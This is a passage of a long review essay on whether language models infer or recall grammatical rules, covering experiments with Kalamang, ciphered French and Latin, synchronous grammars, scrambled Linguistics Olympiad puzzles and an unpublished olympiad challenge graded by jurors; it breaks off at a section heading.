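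These scores are well below those of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.1 because the models are far smaller. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) also tested Kalamang, using grammar books to generate additional training sentences. This raised the score for translation into English by 8.8 points, but only to 21.5 chrF++, which is less than NLLB achieved with the book's own sentences.

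Šnajdr and colleagues describe what their model learned as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new languages. The scores on unrelated languages support this, but the skill may consist largely of careful lookup. A reward based on chrF is high for the right words in roughly the right order, and a correct object marker adds very little to it. A model can therefore improve for a long time by getting better at using a dictionary and adapting a similar sentence.

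## Invented languages whose rules are given in the prompt

The Kalamang experiments could not fully exclude recall. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a language for the experiment. No grammar, dictionary or translation of that language can have been in the training data, so the model's information about it must come from the prompt.

In most experiments of this kind, the prompt states the rules, as it did for Zhuang, so they measure how well a model applies rules, not whether it can infer them. Certain invented sound systems are an exception, because the model must find their rules for itself. Rule application still matters here because a model that cannot apply a rule could not show that it had inferred one, and because the strong version of the parrot claim denies that models can do either.

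### Why Esperanto and Klingon are not new enough

Hobbyists, novelists and reformers have invented hundreds of languages, but many of these are widely available online. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected translated sentences in 21 of them and tested 12 models, at first without giving the models any rules or vocabulary. Esperanto accounts for almost 21 million sentence pairs, and the other 20 languages together for about 430,000.

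Some of these languages, such as Interlingua, borrow their words from natural languages, while others, such as Kotava, have invented vocabularies. "All human beings are born free" is *Tote le esseres human nasce libere* in Interlingua and *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf* in Kotava. The ten models with downloadable weights averaged 21.3 chrF++ when translating into the languages with borrowed words and 9.2 when translating into those with invented vocabularies. In the second group, they would have scored 1.8 points higher by copying the English sentence.

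A model can guess at an invented language that borrows its vocabulary from existing languages. Asked for "This country is small" in Interlingua (*Iste pais es parve*), one small model wrote *Questo país è piccolo*, which is nearly Italian, and another answered in Latin. Scores for the borrowing languages also rose with the amount of text in each language in one model's pretraining data, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. Jeong and colleagues found no such link for the languages made from scratch. Scores for these languages rose more when the prompt included a word list, by 9.8 points against 5.1 for the borrowing languages with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights.

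A model may already know an invented language, even one whose vocabulary was made from scratch. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated "A woman is reading" into correct Klingon without help, while weaker models produced stock phrases such as *nuqneH*, "hello". Models can also learn such a language from a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on about a million tokens of translations raised its score for translating into Klingon from 7.9 to 56.5. A test of learning from the prompt therefore needs a language that did not exist before the experiment.

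### French and Latin in cipher

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. The cipher had to hide the original language but keep its grammar regular. Modern ciphers scramble text so thoroughly that a plural ending no longer looks the same from one word to the next. Simple ciphers that swap one letter for another keep endings consistent, but language models can often read them. The researchers' cipher replaces some letters with single letters and others with pairs of a consonant and a vowel.

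In French, for example, nouns in *-au* and *-eu* form the plural with *-x* instead of *-s*, so *tuyau*, "pipe", becomes *tuyaux*. Under one key, nouns in *-lzu* and *-ozu* take *-he* instead of *-w*, and *puzuglzu* becomes *puzuglzuhe*. The key replaces every *u* with *zu* and every *x* with *he*, so the pattern survives although the words are unrecognisable. For half of the French items, the researchers also reversed the order of the letters. This turned suffixes into prefixes and made sentences run backwards, so they rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own key and was therefore, in effect, in a different language.

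Every prompt contained the dictionary entries for the words in the phrase. Some prompts had only these entries, some also had the relevant excerpts from a grammar, and some had the entries and just the translated examples from those excerpts. The full excerpts included the same examples, so the last two kinds of prompt differ only in the explanations. Most of the words in the dictionaries don't appear in the grammar, so copying an example is usually not enough. In one of the languages, "horse" is *jeugzorc* and "horses" is *jeugzorvàt*, corresponding to French *cheval* and *chevaux*. A model that applies only the usual plural ending writes *jeugzorcçà*, like the mistaken French plural *chevals*.

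The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage it got right on some of the 14 item types when it translated from English and reasoned step by step. With only the dictionary entries, it got nothing right. Answers had to match exactly, except that a misplaced adjective earned half credit and the Latin items allowed any word order.

| What the phrase requires | Examples only | Grammar excerpts | Grammar excerpts, after fine-tuning |
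|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural masculine nouns and adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural feminine nouns and adjectives | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Plural nouns and past participle agreement | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin verb forms, subjects and objects | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 types | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The explanations helped with simple rules, but their benefit disappeared when several rules had to be combined. For example, the dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so in feminine phrases the model had to make them feminine before making them plural. This extra step lowered its score from 31% to 3%. When translating into English, which requires only recognising the forms, the model averaged 32.4% with the excerpts and 22.8% with the examples.

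The examples often do not contain enough information to infer the rule, so the low scores with examples only do not show a failure of rule induction. One illustrative example gives the word for "newspapers" but not its singular.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 items, mostly worked demonstrations of how to apply the grammar. These used new keys and reworded excerpts, so the model could not memorise the test languages. Its average score on the ten French-based types rose from 13% to 88%. When given only the examples, it still scored 1.4% across all 14 types, so it had not learned to break the cipher.

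The model's score stayed below 1% on languages based on Latin, which the training did not include. When it translated those languages into English, its average score over all kinds of prompt even fell, from about 10% to about 1%. The same limit appeared in the intermediate scores for French, which the researchers introduced in seven stages. The model scored zero on phrases with past participle agreement after five stages, and 48% after the sixth, which covered that rule. However, a version trained only on two of the more complex stages generalized to simple plurals, scoring 92%.

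The model seems to have mostly learned procedures for the constructions in its training set. It did more than memorise words, because it carried out these procedures in languages it had never seen, but it did not learn to follow grammars in general. Fine-tuning can also inflate a score. Given only dictionary entries, the fine-tuned model translated 81% of the plural phrases into English correctly, up from zero. Nothing in the prompt explained the plural, so the model had probably learned what kind of phrase to expect.

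GPT-4o-mini did far better on simple plurals when the same examples came with an explanation. This contradicts the claim some readers took from the Kalamang ablation, that models make no use of grammatical explanations. But differences between the two experiments help reconcile their results. Marmonier and colleagues selected the relevant passages and dictionary entries for the model, while Gemini had to find them in a whole book. Marmonier and colleagues also required exact forms, which add little to a chrF++ score. And their model failed almost completely when a phrase needed several rules, as nearly every sentence of a real language does.

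### Grammars that produce two languages at once

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* avoids both borrowed grammar and prose. Its prompts contain a formal grammar, a sentence to translate, and no examples. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols or words until only words are left. In a synchronous one, each rule has two right-hand sides, so that it builds a sentence and its translation together. Three rules are enough for a tiny one, here with words from the paper's sample prompt:

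S → ⟨N V, V N⟩

N → ⟨*sirlob*, *zatpuj*⟩

V → ⟨*rofxew*, *tuvrol*⟩

S stands for a sentence, N for a noun and V for a verb. The first rule puts the noun before the verb in the first language and after it in the second. The other two rules supply the words. Together, the three rules produce *sirlob rofxew* and its translation, *tuvrol zatpuj*. To translate, a model must work out which rules produced the first sentence and then apply the second-language half of each.

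The researchers generated grammars with up to about 8,000 rules, which also covered objects, articles, adjectives and clauses within clauses. The words were random, and each sentence had one correct translation. The next table gives the percentage of exact translations when the verb came before the object in the first language and after it in the second.

| Number of rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
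| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 |

Longer sentences were also harder, though the effect was smaller. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged across grammar sizes, fell from 95% for sentences of about five words to 73% for those of about 36. The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In a separate experiment with the same two word orders and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 translated 21% of the sentences correctly.

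The large grammars were probably difficult mainly because of their vocabulary. Their sizes suggest that each had the same 37 or so structural rules and that the rest were pairs of words. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the second language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. Changing the word order of the second language made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order that fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. A preference for familiar word orders, which might explain the Zapotec puzzle, did not stop GPT-5 from following a stated rule.

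By contrast, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, translated only 4.6% of sentences exactly with 57 rules. But 80% of its answers contained exactly the right words, so it usually got only their order wrong. When the two languages had the same word order, it translated 89% exactly with a grammar of similar size. It was apparently replacing words one by one and ignoring the rules for reordering them. A test using only languages with the same word order would not have revealed this, and neither would chrF++, which gave the faulty translations 86 out of 100. GPT-5 likewise scored 91 on chrF++ with the largest grammar, though it got fewer than half of the sentences right.

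The researchers also changed the script of the second language. GPT-5 did best with the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks, it did not produce a single exact translation, although the rules were no harder. It sometimes invented words or mixed in characters from other scripts. A model can therefore follow the grammar correctly and still fail a test like this because it cannot reliably write the answer.

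The researchers conclude that models can translate from a description alone. But the grammars are much cleaner than a linguist's prose. They have no ambiguity, and each word matches exactly one word in the other language, except for verbs that agree with their subjects in only one of the languages. The researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what models could do with this part of real translation.

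### Rules that work against familiar patterns

An invented language may resemble natural ones closely enough for familiar patterns to help a model. Zimmerman and colleagues chose rules for which those patterns would usually lead to a wrong answer. They described the rules in ordinary English, gave no example outputs, and ran each of seven tasks 50 times on each of five models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2, and Qwen3-32B, which they counted as two models because they tested it with its reasoning mode on and off.

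One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it presented the same pairs as the morphemes of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed their prompts, both versions would produce similar numbers of rare pairs. In a typical GPT-4o story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first version and 57% in the second. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two versions.

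A second group required an extra, irrelevant verb marked with *-qw* beside each verb. When the prompt also said that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs, even though related verbs usually occur together in English.

The hardest task was a translation into digits and punctuation marks, with about 17 rules. The digit 3 stands for a pronoun, 7 for a parent, 8 for "cat" and 9 for "be". A 5 marks a word as female or past tense, 4 and 6 mark possession, and 0 separates words. "Her mother's cat was" becomes 354075608095. The first word, 354, is a pronoun marked as female and possessive. Qwen's median score with its reasoning mode on was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match with the answer. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of zero. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen occasionally got translation tasks exactly right.

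To check whether the answers had leaked into the training data, the researchers searched eight large text collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, a statement that zero is the word boundary or space symbol, which occurred up to four times per collection in unrelated texts. They also checked which word or symbol would most often come next in these collections after each of 12 versions of the translation prompts. That word or symbol was part of the correct answer for only one version.

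This makes it unlikely that any model had memorised the answers, but the search does not settle the matter. The collections searched include OLMo's training data, but OLMo failed the digit task. Qwen and GPT-4o did better, and nobody outside the companies can search all of their training data. During early trials, ChatGPT also seemed to retain part of a rule weeks later. Zimmerman and colleagues report this and consider a leak very unlikely.

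They conclude that the strong parrot claim is false. That claim says models can never go beyond surface patterns, so one clear counterexample would be enough to refute it. The stories are not a clear counterexample, since a model could produce strange letters just because requests for an invented language usually precede strange-looking text. Words such as "unrelated" in a prompt could also make unrelated verbs more likely. The translation into digits is much harder to explain this way, because the right answer depends on combining many arbitrary rules. But the exact answers were rare and came from one model, and the other comparisons were mostly with random strings, which a partly correct answer can easily beat.

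GPT-5's results with formal grammars are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. When the grammar was small, the model translated about 97% of sentences exactly, even though the words had never occurred together before and it had no examples to copy. Calling this pattern matching would stretch the term to cover following any new set of rules, and the parrot claim would then no longer imply that models will fail at anything in particular. A narrower claim, that models can follow written rules but cannot infer unstated ones, could still be true, because neither set of experiments tests it.

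## Olympiad puzzles rewritten in scrambled spelling

The formal grammars and digit codes tested whether a model can follow rules stated in the prompt. Olympiad puzzles require the solver to infer the rules, but they use real languages that a model may already know. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the puzzles but changed the spelling of the languages, so that a model would have to infer the rules without recognising the language.

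### The contest and the no-context baseline

The puzzles come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, one of many national contests. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (Neacşu, 2026) reports that 43 territories took part in the international contest in 2025. The UK contest has five levels (Breakthrough, Foundation, Intermediate, Advanced and Round 2), and the two easiest are for children aged about 10 to 14. Each puzzle has a short preamble about the language, a context containing the data, and several questions.

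About 45% of the puzzles, including the one in Ayutla Mixe, use the Rosetta Stone format, which gives sentences with their translations. Another 28% are Match-Ups, which list the sentences and translations separately for the solver to pair. Majmudar and colleagues reprint a Match-Up from 2015 with six Polish sentences. *Piotr kupił kiełbasę* must be "Peter bought the sausage", because of the name. The only other sentence with *kiełbasę*, *Kot zjadł kiełbasę*, doesn't mention Alice, so it must be "The cat ate the sausage" and not "Alice bought the cheese".

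In *LINGOLY*, Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on 90 of the UK puzzles, with 1,133 questions in total. To measure recall, they also recorded each model's no-context baseline, which is its score without the data that a solver is supposed to need. On the harder problems, the best model answered 38.7% correctly with the data and about 14% without it, a difference of 24.7 points.

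Choudhary and colleagues used a similar check to clean their own data. They discarded 22 of 45 LINGOLY puzzles because of the answers models gave without the context. They also discarded 7 of 48 modeLing puzzles, although these were newly written and in languages with very few resources.

As with Kalamang, a model that scores low without the context may still have partial memories that help once the prompt supplies the words. Subtracting that score doesn't remove this advantage, which is the main reason for changing the spelling as well.

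### Swapping letters without breaking the rule

Olympiad organisers sometimes disguise a language slightly, for example by writing *aa* for *â*, which is enough to keep a search engine from finding it. Khouja and colleagues wanted to keep models from recognising the language too, so they replaced most of the letters with others from the same language. They could not choose the replacements at random, because many rules depend on how letters sound.

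The main example is the Turkish suffix meaning "without", which has four forms. The last vowel of the word determines which one to use. The suffix is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı* (an *i* without a dot, which is a different vowel). The suffix vowel always matches the last vowel of the word in lip shape and in whether it is pronounced towards the front or the back of the mouth. Linguists call this vowel harmony.

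The next table applies two different swaps to four common Turkish words. For simplicity, it changes only the vowels.

| Turkish word | With the suffix | Pairs of vowels moved together | Only *e* and *a* exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ev*, "house" | *evsiz* | *ov*, *ovsuz* | *av*, *avsiz* |
| *tuz*, "salt" | *tuzsuz* | *tız*, *tızsız* | *tuz*, *tuzsuz* |
| *süt*, "milk" | *sütsüz* | *sit*, *sitsiz* | *süt*, *sütsüz* |
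| *yağ*, "fat" | *yağsız* | *yöğ*, *yöğsüz* | *yeğ*, *yeğsız* |

In the third column, *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*; *o* and *u* become *a* and *ı*; *a* and *ı* become *ö* and *ü*; and *ö* and *ü* become *e* and *i*. None of the words is recognisable, but the rule has not changed. A word with *o* still takes *-suz*, and a word with *ö* still takes *-süz*.

The swap in the last column breaks the pairs, although it looks milder. Words with *a* now take *-siz*, and words with *e* take *-sız*. A solver could still memorise which suffix follows each vowel in the examples, but the sounds no longer help predict the suffix for other vowels. A model might therefore do worse on this version simply because the puzzle is harder.

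Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each puzzle. In Somali, for example, a verb ending that normally begins with *t* begins with *d* after certain consonants made in the throat, including *q*, *c* and *x*. Those consonants could change places only with each other, and *t* and *d* stayed as they were. The researchers treated combinations such as *sh* as single letters. They also removed the names of languages and places that might give the answer away.

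The researchers left some words unscrambled, including the names of people, gods and sacred places. In a puzzle in Taa, a language of southern Africa, they also kept *bòkòsè*, because many contestants had started by guessing that it was a loanword meaning "box". Changing it would have made the puzzle harder. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the scrambled puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

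### Original, scrambled and worst-case scores

The benchmark has 82 puzzles, with up to six scrambled versions of each. The originals and scrambled versions together contain 6,995 items. Only exact matches count, so Claude Opus 4.1 got no credit for answering *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*, the Ulwa word for "your iguana" when speaking to several people.

Suppose a question has *m* parts, and let L(k, p) be 1 if the model gets part *k* right in version *p*, and 0 if it doesn't. Version 0 is the original, and versions 1 to 6 are scrambled. The three scores for the question are:

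original = (1/m) × Σₖ L(k, 0)

scrambled = (1/6m) × Σₚ Σₖ L(k, p), for p from 1 to 6

worst case = (1/m) × minₚ Σₖ L(k, p)

For example, a model might get all four parts right in the original, and 4, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2 right in the scrambled versions. It would score 100% on the original, 75% on average on the scrambled versions and 50% in the worst case. The researchers average these scores over the questions in each puzzle and then over the 82 puzzles.

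GPT-5 scored highest, with about 59% on the original puzzles and 48% on the scrambled versions. Its scrambled score was 81% at the Breakthrough level but about 31% in Round 2. Models did better when they could reason for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the scrambled versions with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off. The small model o3-mini scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one.

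GPT-5's worst-case score was 29%. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, since the same steps solve every version. But the lowest of several scores will be low for any model that makes occasional mistakes. If a model had an 80% chance of getting a one-part question right, whatever the spelling, it would get all six scrambled versions right only 26% of the time. Giving the model one version six times would show how much of the drop comes from spelling rather than chance.

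The researchers read some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning. In puzzles it solved in every version, it identified the parts of words and their meanings, such as a verb prefix *si-* that went with "they". More often, it analysed the same data repeatedly and came to different conclusions. In another small experiment, the researchers added the solution steps to the prompts for two puzzles, and the average score of four models on the scrambled versions rose from 66% to 76%. Finding the rules was evidently part of the difficulty, but the models still made mistakes when they had expert guidance.

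The newest models tested include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and the paper has no scores for their successors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models have since reached medal level on unpublished problems marked by the international contest's own jury, so the scores above are probably a poor guide to what models can do now.

### Lost recall or harder reading?

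Khouja and colleagues interpret the drop from 59% to 48% as the part of the original score that came from knowing the languages or the puzzles. But scrambled words may also be harder for any solver to read, or may be less suited to the way models divide up text, and both explanations need to be ruled out.

The clearest sign of recall comes from questions asked without the puzzle's examples. GPT-4o correctly answered 8% of these in the original spelling but only 2% in the scrambled spelling. Excluding digits, single letters and yes-or-no answers, which are easier to guess, its score fell from 7% to 1%. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Difficulty reading scrambled examples is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model was given no examples. Recall may matter less when the examples are present, since a model might then use them instead.

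To separate memory of the language from memory of the puzzle, the researchers obtained five difficult problems from the 2025 contest before they were online and gave them to four models.

| Model | Original 2025 problems | Scrambled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse on the scrambled versions of five problems whose answers they could not have seen, so memorised answers can't fully explain the drop. Five problems are too few to measure the size of the drop, and it could equally be because the models relied on knowledge of the languages or because the scrambled text was harder to read.

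Across the benchmark, scores fell more for languages with more speakers, and the link was statistically significant at the two hardest levels, for both reasoning models and others. Scores fell by 59 percentage points for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 for the Italian one. In a few puzzles, including those in Navajo and Tadaksahak, a language of Mali and Niger, scores rose on some scrambled versions. If scrambling only made words harder to read, scores should fall about as much for small languages as for large ones. The number of speakers is a crude measure of how much text a model has seen. For example, Finnish has far fewer speakers than Japanese, but a great deal of Finnish is online.

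Tokenisation could produce the same pattern. A Finnish word in its normal spelling may break into familiar tokens, while a scrambled one breaks into odd fragments. Scrambling would change the tokenisation of a small language less, because its words were never common enough to get tokens of their own. To test this, Khouja and colleagues used Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion weights. They made it process the puzzle language letter by letter, either by putting dashes between the letters or by making each character a separate token.

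| How Aya 23 processed the words | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per character | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Neither change improved any score, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. But Aya may have been too weak to benefit. It got more than 90% of the questions wrong in every condition, and Choudhary and colleagues found that separating the morphemes helped models that had been scoring above 15% on those puzzles but made little difference to most of the weaker ones. The dashes also cut the gap between original and scrambled puzzles from 3.7 points to 0.6. The experiment cannot show why. The dashes may have made the tokens equally bad in both versions, which would mean that tokens had caused much of the gap, or they may have disguised the original words so well that Aya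 could no longer recall them.

### The trial with 172 people

Khouja and colleagues tested how much harder scrambling makes the puzzles for a solver who knows none of the languages. They recruited 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one of six easy puzzles, half of them in the original spelling and half in a scrambled one. The researchers chose languages that Google Translate couldn't help with. They also replaced some words so that participants would not find the solutions online.

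The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the scrambled spelling, a drop of 5.7 points. On the same six problems, the reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points. For models in general, the paper gives a drop of 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix that averages over all the models in the study. The table uses the appendix, which has the results for each puzzle.

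| Language | People, original | People, scrambled | Models, original | Models, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 27.7% |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 19.6% |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | 44.8% | 16.9% |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

If the average drop for people is a fair estimate of the effect of harder reading, that effect could account for about half of GPT-5's 11-point drop on the whole benchmark. But the estimate has a standard error of about three points, so the true effect on people could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, enough to account for GPT-5's entire drop. Many participants also found the puzzles nearly impossible. Random guessing would have scored 9%, and the group started so close to that level that its score couldn't fall much.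 The appendix warns against attributing all of a model's drop to its knowledge of the language.

Results on the individual puzzles suggest that scrambling hurt people and models for different reasons. Models' scores fell most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, the two puzzles on which people did slightly better after scrambling, and least on Kabyle and Amele, where people's scores fell most. Ligurian is a Romance language of north-western Italy, so a model that knows Italian could recognise many of its words. With the scrambled spelling, the models scored below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Only about 14 people attempted each version of a puzzle, so chance may explain some of the contrast between people and models, but one would not expect that contrast if scrambling just made reading harder for everyone.

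The similar drops for reasoning models and people therefore don't show that recall is unimportant. Models should have had little to recall about the six languages, apart from resemblances like that between Ligurian and Italian, so harder reading may well explain most of what reasoning models lost on them. But it can hardly explain drops of almost 60 points in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, unless tokenisation does far more damage in those languages than anyone has shown. Because the average drop mixes languages that models know well with others they barely know, it is not a good measure of recall in either group.

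Scrambling also doesn't prevent interpolation. In the Turkish puzzle, a model could answer correctly by copying the suffix from an example word with the same last vowel as the new word. A high score on scrambled puzzles is good evidence that a model used the examples, but weaker evidence that it inferred the rule.

### Well-known languages and difficult word forms

Majmudar and Filatova (*Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, 2025) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the LINGOLY puzzles in their normal spelling. It solved 19 of the 90 puzzles perfectly, but only four of those were from the two hardest levels. Most of the 19 were in well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. Khouja and colleagues found the largest drops in three of these languages, so o1 probably relied a good deal on recall to solve those puzzles.

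By contrast, o1 scored 48% on a puzzle in Afrihili, an invented pan-African language with a regular grammar and few texts. Contestants averaged 89%. A solver good at inferring rules should find such a language easy, although a single puzzle is weak evidence.

Two puzzles about alphabets show o1 using knowledge from outside the prompt. One asks the solver to match Georgian place names to their English equivalents by working out the letters. The expected answer for one name was *Sakartvelo*, the Georgian name for Georgia, but o1 wrote "Georgia". Majmudar and Filatova then made a similar puzzle with Greek capital letters. Asked for *ΕΛΛΑΔΑ*, o1 answered *Elláda*, with an accent that appears nowhere in the puzzle, and added that this was the modern Greek name for Greece. They conclude that models use their knowledge of a language whenever they can. The examples show that o1 recognised the languages,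 but it may also have worked out the letters.

On most topics, o1 scored higher than the average contestant. Majmudar and Filatova say that this holds at every level of difficulty, but their figures include exceptions. In Round 2, o1 scored 31% on puzzles about sound patterns, where contestants averaged 37%, and 2% on puzzles about compound words, where they averaged 16%. It also scored lower than contestants at the three hardest levels of puzzles on writing systems, with 24.5% against their 45.2% in Round 2. The researchers had to present those puzzles as images, so o1 may have had trouble recognising the symbols.

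Choudhary and colleagues looked for the features that make puzzles difficult, excluding puzzles that models could answer without context. They labelled 64 puzzles with 50 linguistic features. Models did worse on puzzles with more features related to word forms, with a correlation of −0.64 for GPT-4o and −0.74 for DeepSeek-R1. Every model in their main experiment solved a puzzle in Engenni, a language of Nigeria, that had no such features. On a puzzle in Bangime, a language of Mali, most models missed only the one question that needed a person suffix.

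Models also did better when a puzzle's features resembled English, though this correlation was weaker (0.26 for GPT-4o). They did worse when the examples contained barely enough evidence for a rule (−0.57). This is what one would expect of a solver that relies on the data, since extra examples give it a chance to notice and discard a wrong rule. Harder puzzles tend to have several of these properties at once, and the correlations don't show which one matters most. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Goyal and Dan in which models again had particular trouble with puzzles that require extracting rules.

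### The same sentences in two formats

Majmudar and colleagues changed the format of the puzzles instead of the spelling. They turned 96 Rosetta Stone puzzles into Match-Ups by adding the correct answers to the examples and shuffling the translations. The two versions of each puzzle use the same language and sentences, but only the Rosetta Stone version shows which translation belongs to which sentence.

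In October 2025 they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 of the pairs. Two school students with experience in such contests worked on 16 of those pairs, and each student was given only one version of each puzzle. These are the average scores on the harder puzzles that the students attempted, with two puzzles in each row.

| Topic and format | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
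| Word forms, Rosetta Stone | 77.5% | 93% | 97.5% |
| Word forms, Match-Up | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Word forms and syntax, Rosetta Stone | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| Word forms and syntax, Match-Up | 22% | 96% | 100% |
| Word forms, syntax and meaning, Rosetta Stone | 67.5% | 72% | 91% |
| Word forms, syntax and meaning, Match-Up | 4% | 100% | 50% |
| Syntax, Rosetta Stone | 64% | 72% | 89% |
| Syntax, Match-Up | 56.6% | 63% | 100% |

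Both the models and the students tended to solve a Match-Up completely or fail almost completely. The format makes this more likely, because each wrong pairing takes a translation away from another sentence, so an early mistake can make all the later pairings wrong. Majmudar and colleagues also gave zero to any answer in alphabetical order, assuming the model had given up.

The comparison gives some evidence about recall, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. A model that knew a language well could read the sentences and match them to their translations, so it should find a Match-Up easy. Gemini scored 93% on the word-form puzzles when it was given the pairs and zero when it was not, so it probably relied on the pairs in the prompt rather than on knowledge of the languages. It may also have remembered the published answers, which would help with the original puzzles but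 much less with the shuffled ones. Each row has only two puzzles, so one abandoned attempt halves the average. The result would need repeating with many more puzzles, preferably in scrambled spelling.

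## Unpublished olympiad problems graded by the contest jury

Nearly all the puzzles in the olympiad experiments were online, with their answers, before anyone gave them to a model. In 2026, *The IOL-AI Challenge* avoided this by using International Linguistics Olympiad problems while they were still secret. Members of the contest's jury then graded five of the AI systems with the marking schemes they use for students.

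Most countries choose their contestants for the international olympiad through national contests like the British one. In July 2026, 255 students competed in Bucharest. Each worked alone for six hours on five 20-point problems. The jury awarded 14 gold, 30 silver and 40 bronze medals, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026*.

### Five secret problems

Members of the jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to a private dataset that neither the entrants nor the other organisers could see. Teams submitted a model and a script to run it, which the organisers ran on a computer with no internet connection. The competition lasted a month and closed on 26 July, the day the olympiad began. Each entry had 30 minutes on one modest graphics card, so the largest practical models had about 14 billion weights.

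The organisers also tested 15 existing models without these limits, including the leading commercial models, which run on outside companies' servers. They left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because using it would have required data retention.

The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2026) gives these details of the five languages:

| Language | Speakers | What the solver must work out |
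|---|---|---|
| Central Yup'ik | About 10,000, in Alaska | Spelling and pronunciation in two dialects |
| Yélî Dnye | About 5,000, on Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | Words for colours |
| Iquito | Fewer than 100, in the Peruvian Amazon | Word order |
| Sakurabiat | About 13, in the Brazilian Amazon | Words for relatives |
| Komnzo | About 250, in a village in Papua New Guinea | Verb forms |

The Komnzo problem has 14 sentences with translations, of which these six are enough for one of its questions. "You" is always plural.

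| Komnzo | English |
|---|---|
| kayé thewafé | I met them yesterday |
| nümä thefafake | We held you a week ago |
| kayé nznästh | They called us yesterday |
| nümä zwäsath | They called me a week ago |
| nümä zwemarath | You saw me a week ago |
| nümä ewagrwa | I was meeting them a week ago |

The solver must translate "You held me yesterday". The two sentences about calling suggest that *nzn-* means "us", *zw-* means "me" and *-th* means "they". The verb for "You saw me" also ends in *-th*, so that ending covers "you" as well. The root *-faf-*, "held", comes from *thefafake*. The vowel before the root is *ä* or *e*, and always *e* when the root starts with a consonant followed by *a*. The answer is *kayé zwefafth*. Replacing the root in *zwemarath*, the most similar example, gives the wrong form *zwefafath*, which has the *-a-* that goes with "a week ago".

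Milev (2026), who wrote the problem, reports in the presentation *Problem #5* that contestants averaged 5.94 points out of 20 on it, the lowest average of the five problems.

### Points for answers and points for rules

For each problem, a group of jurors writes a marking scheme that awards points for answers and, separately, for each main rule the contestant states. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *IOL rules and guidelines for contestants* warns that even a correct answer earns fewer points without an explanation, and that conflicting explanations lose points. Contestants must summarise the facts they found, not describe how they found them.

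The jury's score is a better measure of rule induction than exact match because it includes points for the rule. A solver that adapts a similar example may get the answer right but will not earn those points. On the Yélî Dnye problem, however, the jury marked only the answers, although one question asked how the language expresses colours.

Jurors graded the AI solutions in the week after the olympiad, from printouts that did not name the model. At least two jurors separately graded each solution, then settled any differences, mostly by discussion.

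### One gold, one silver

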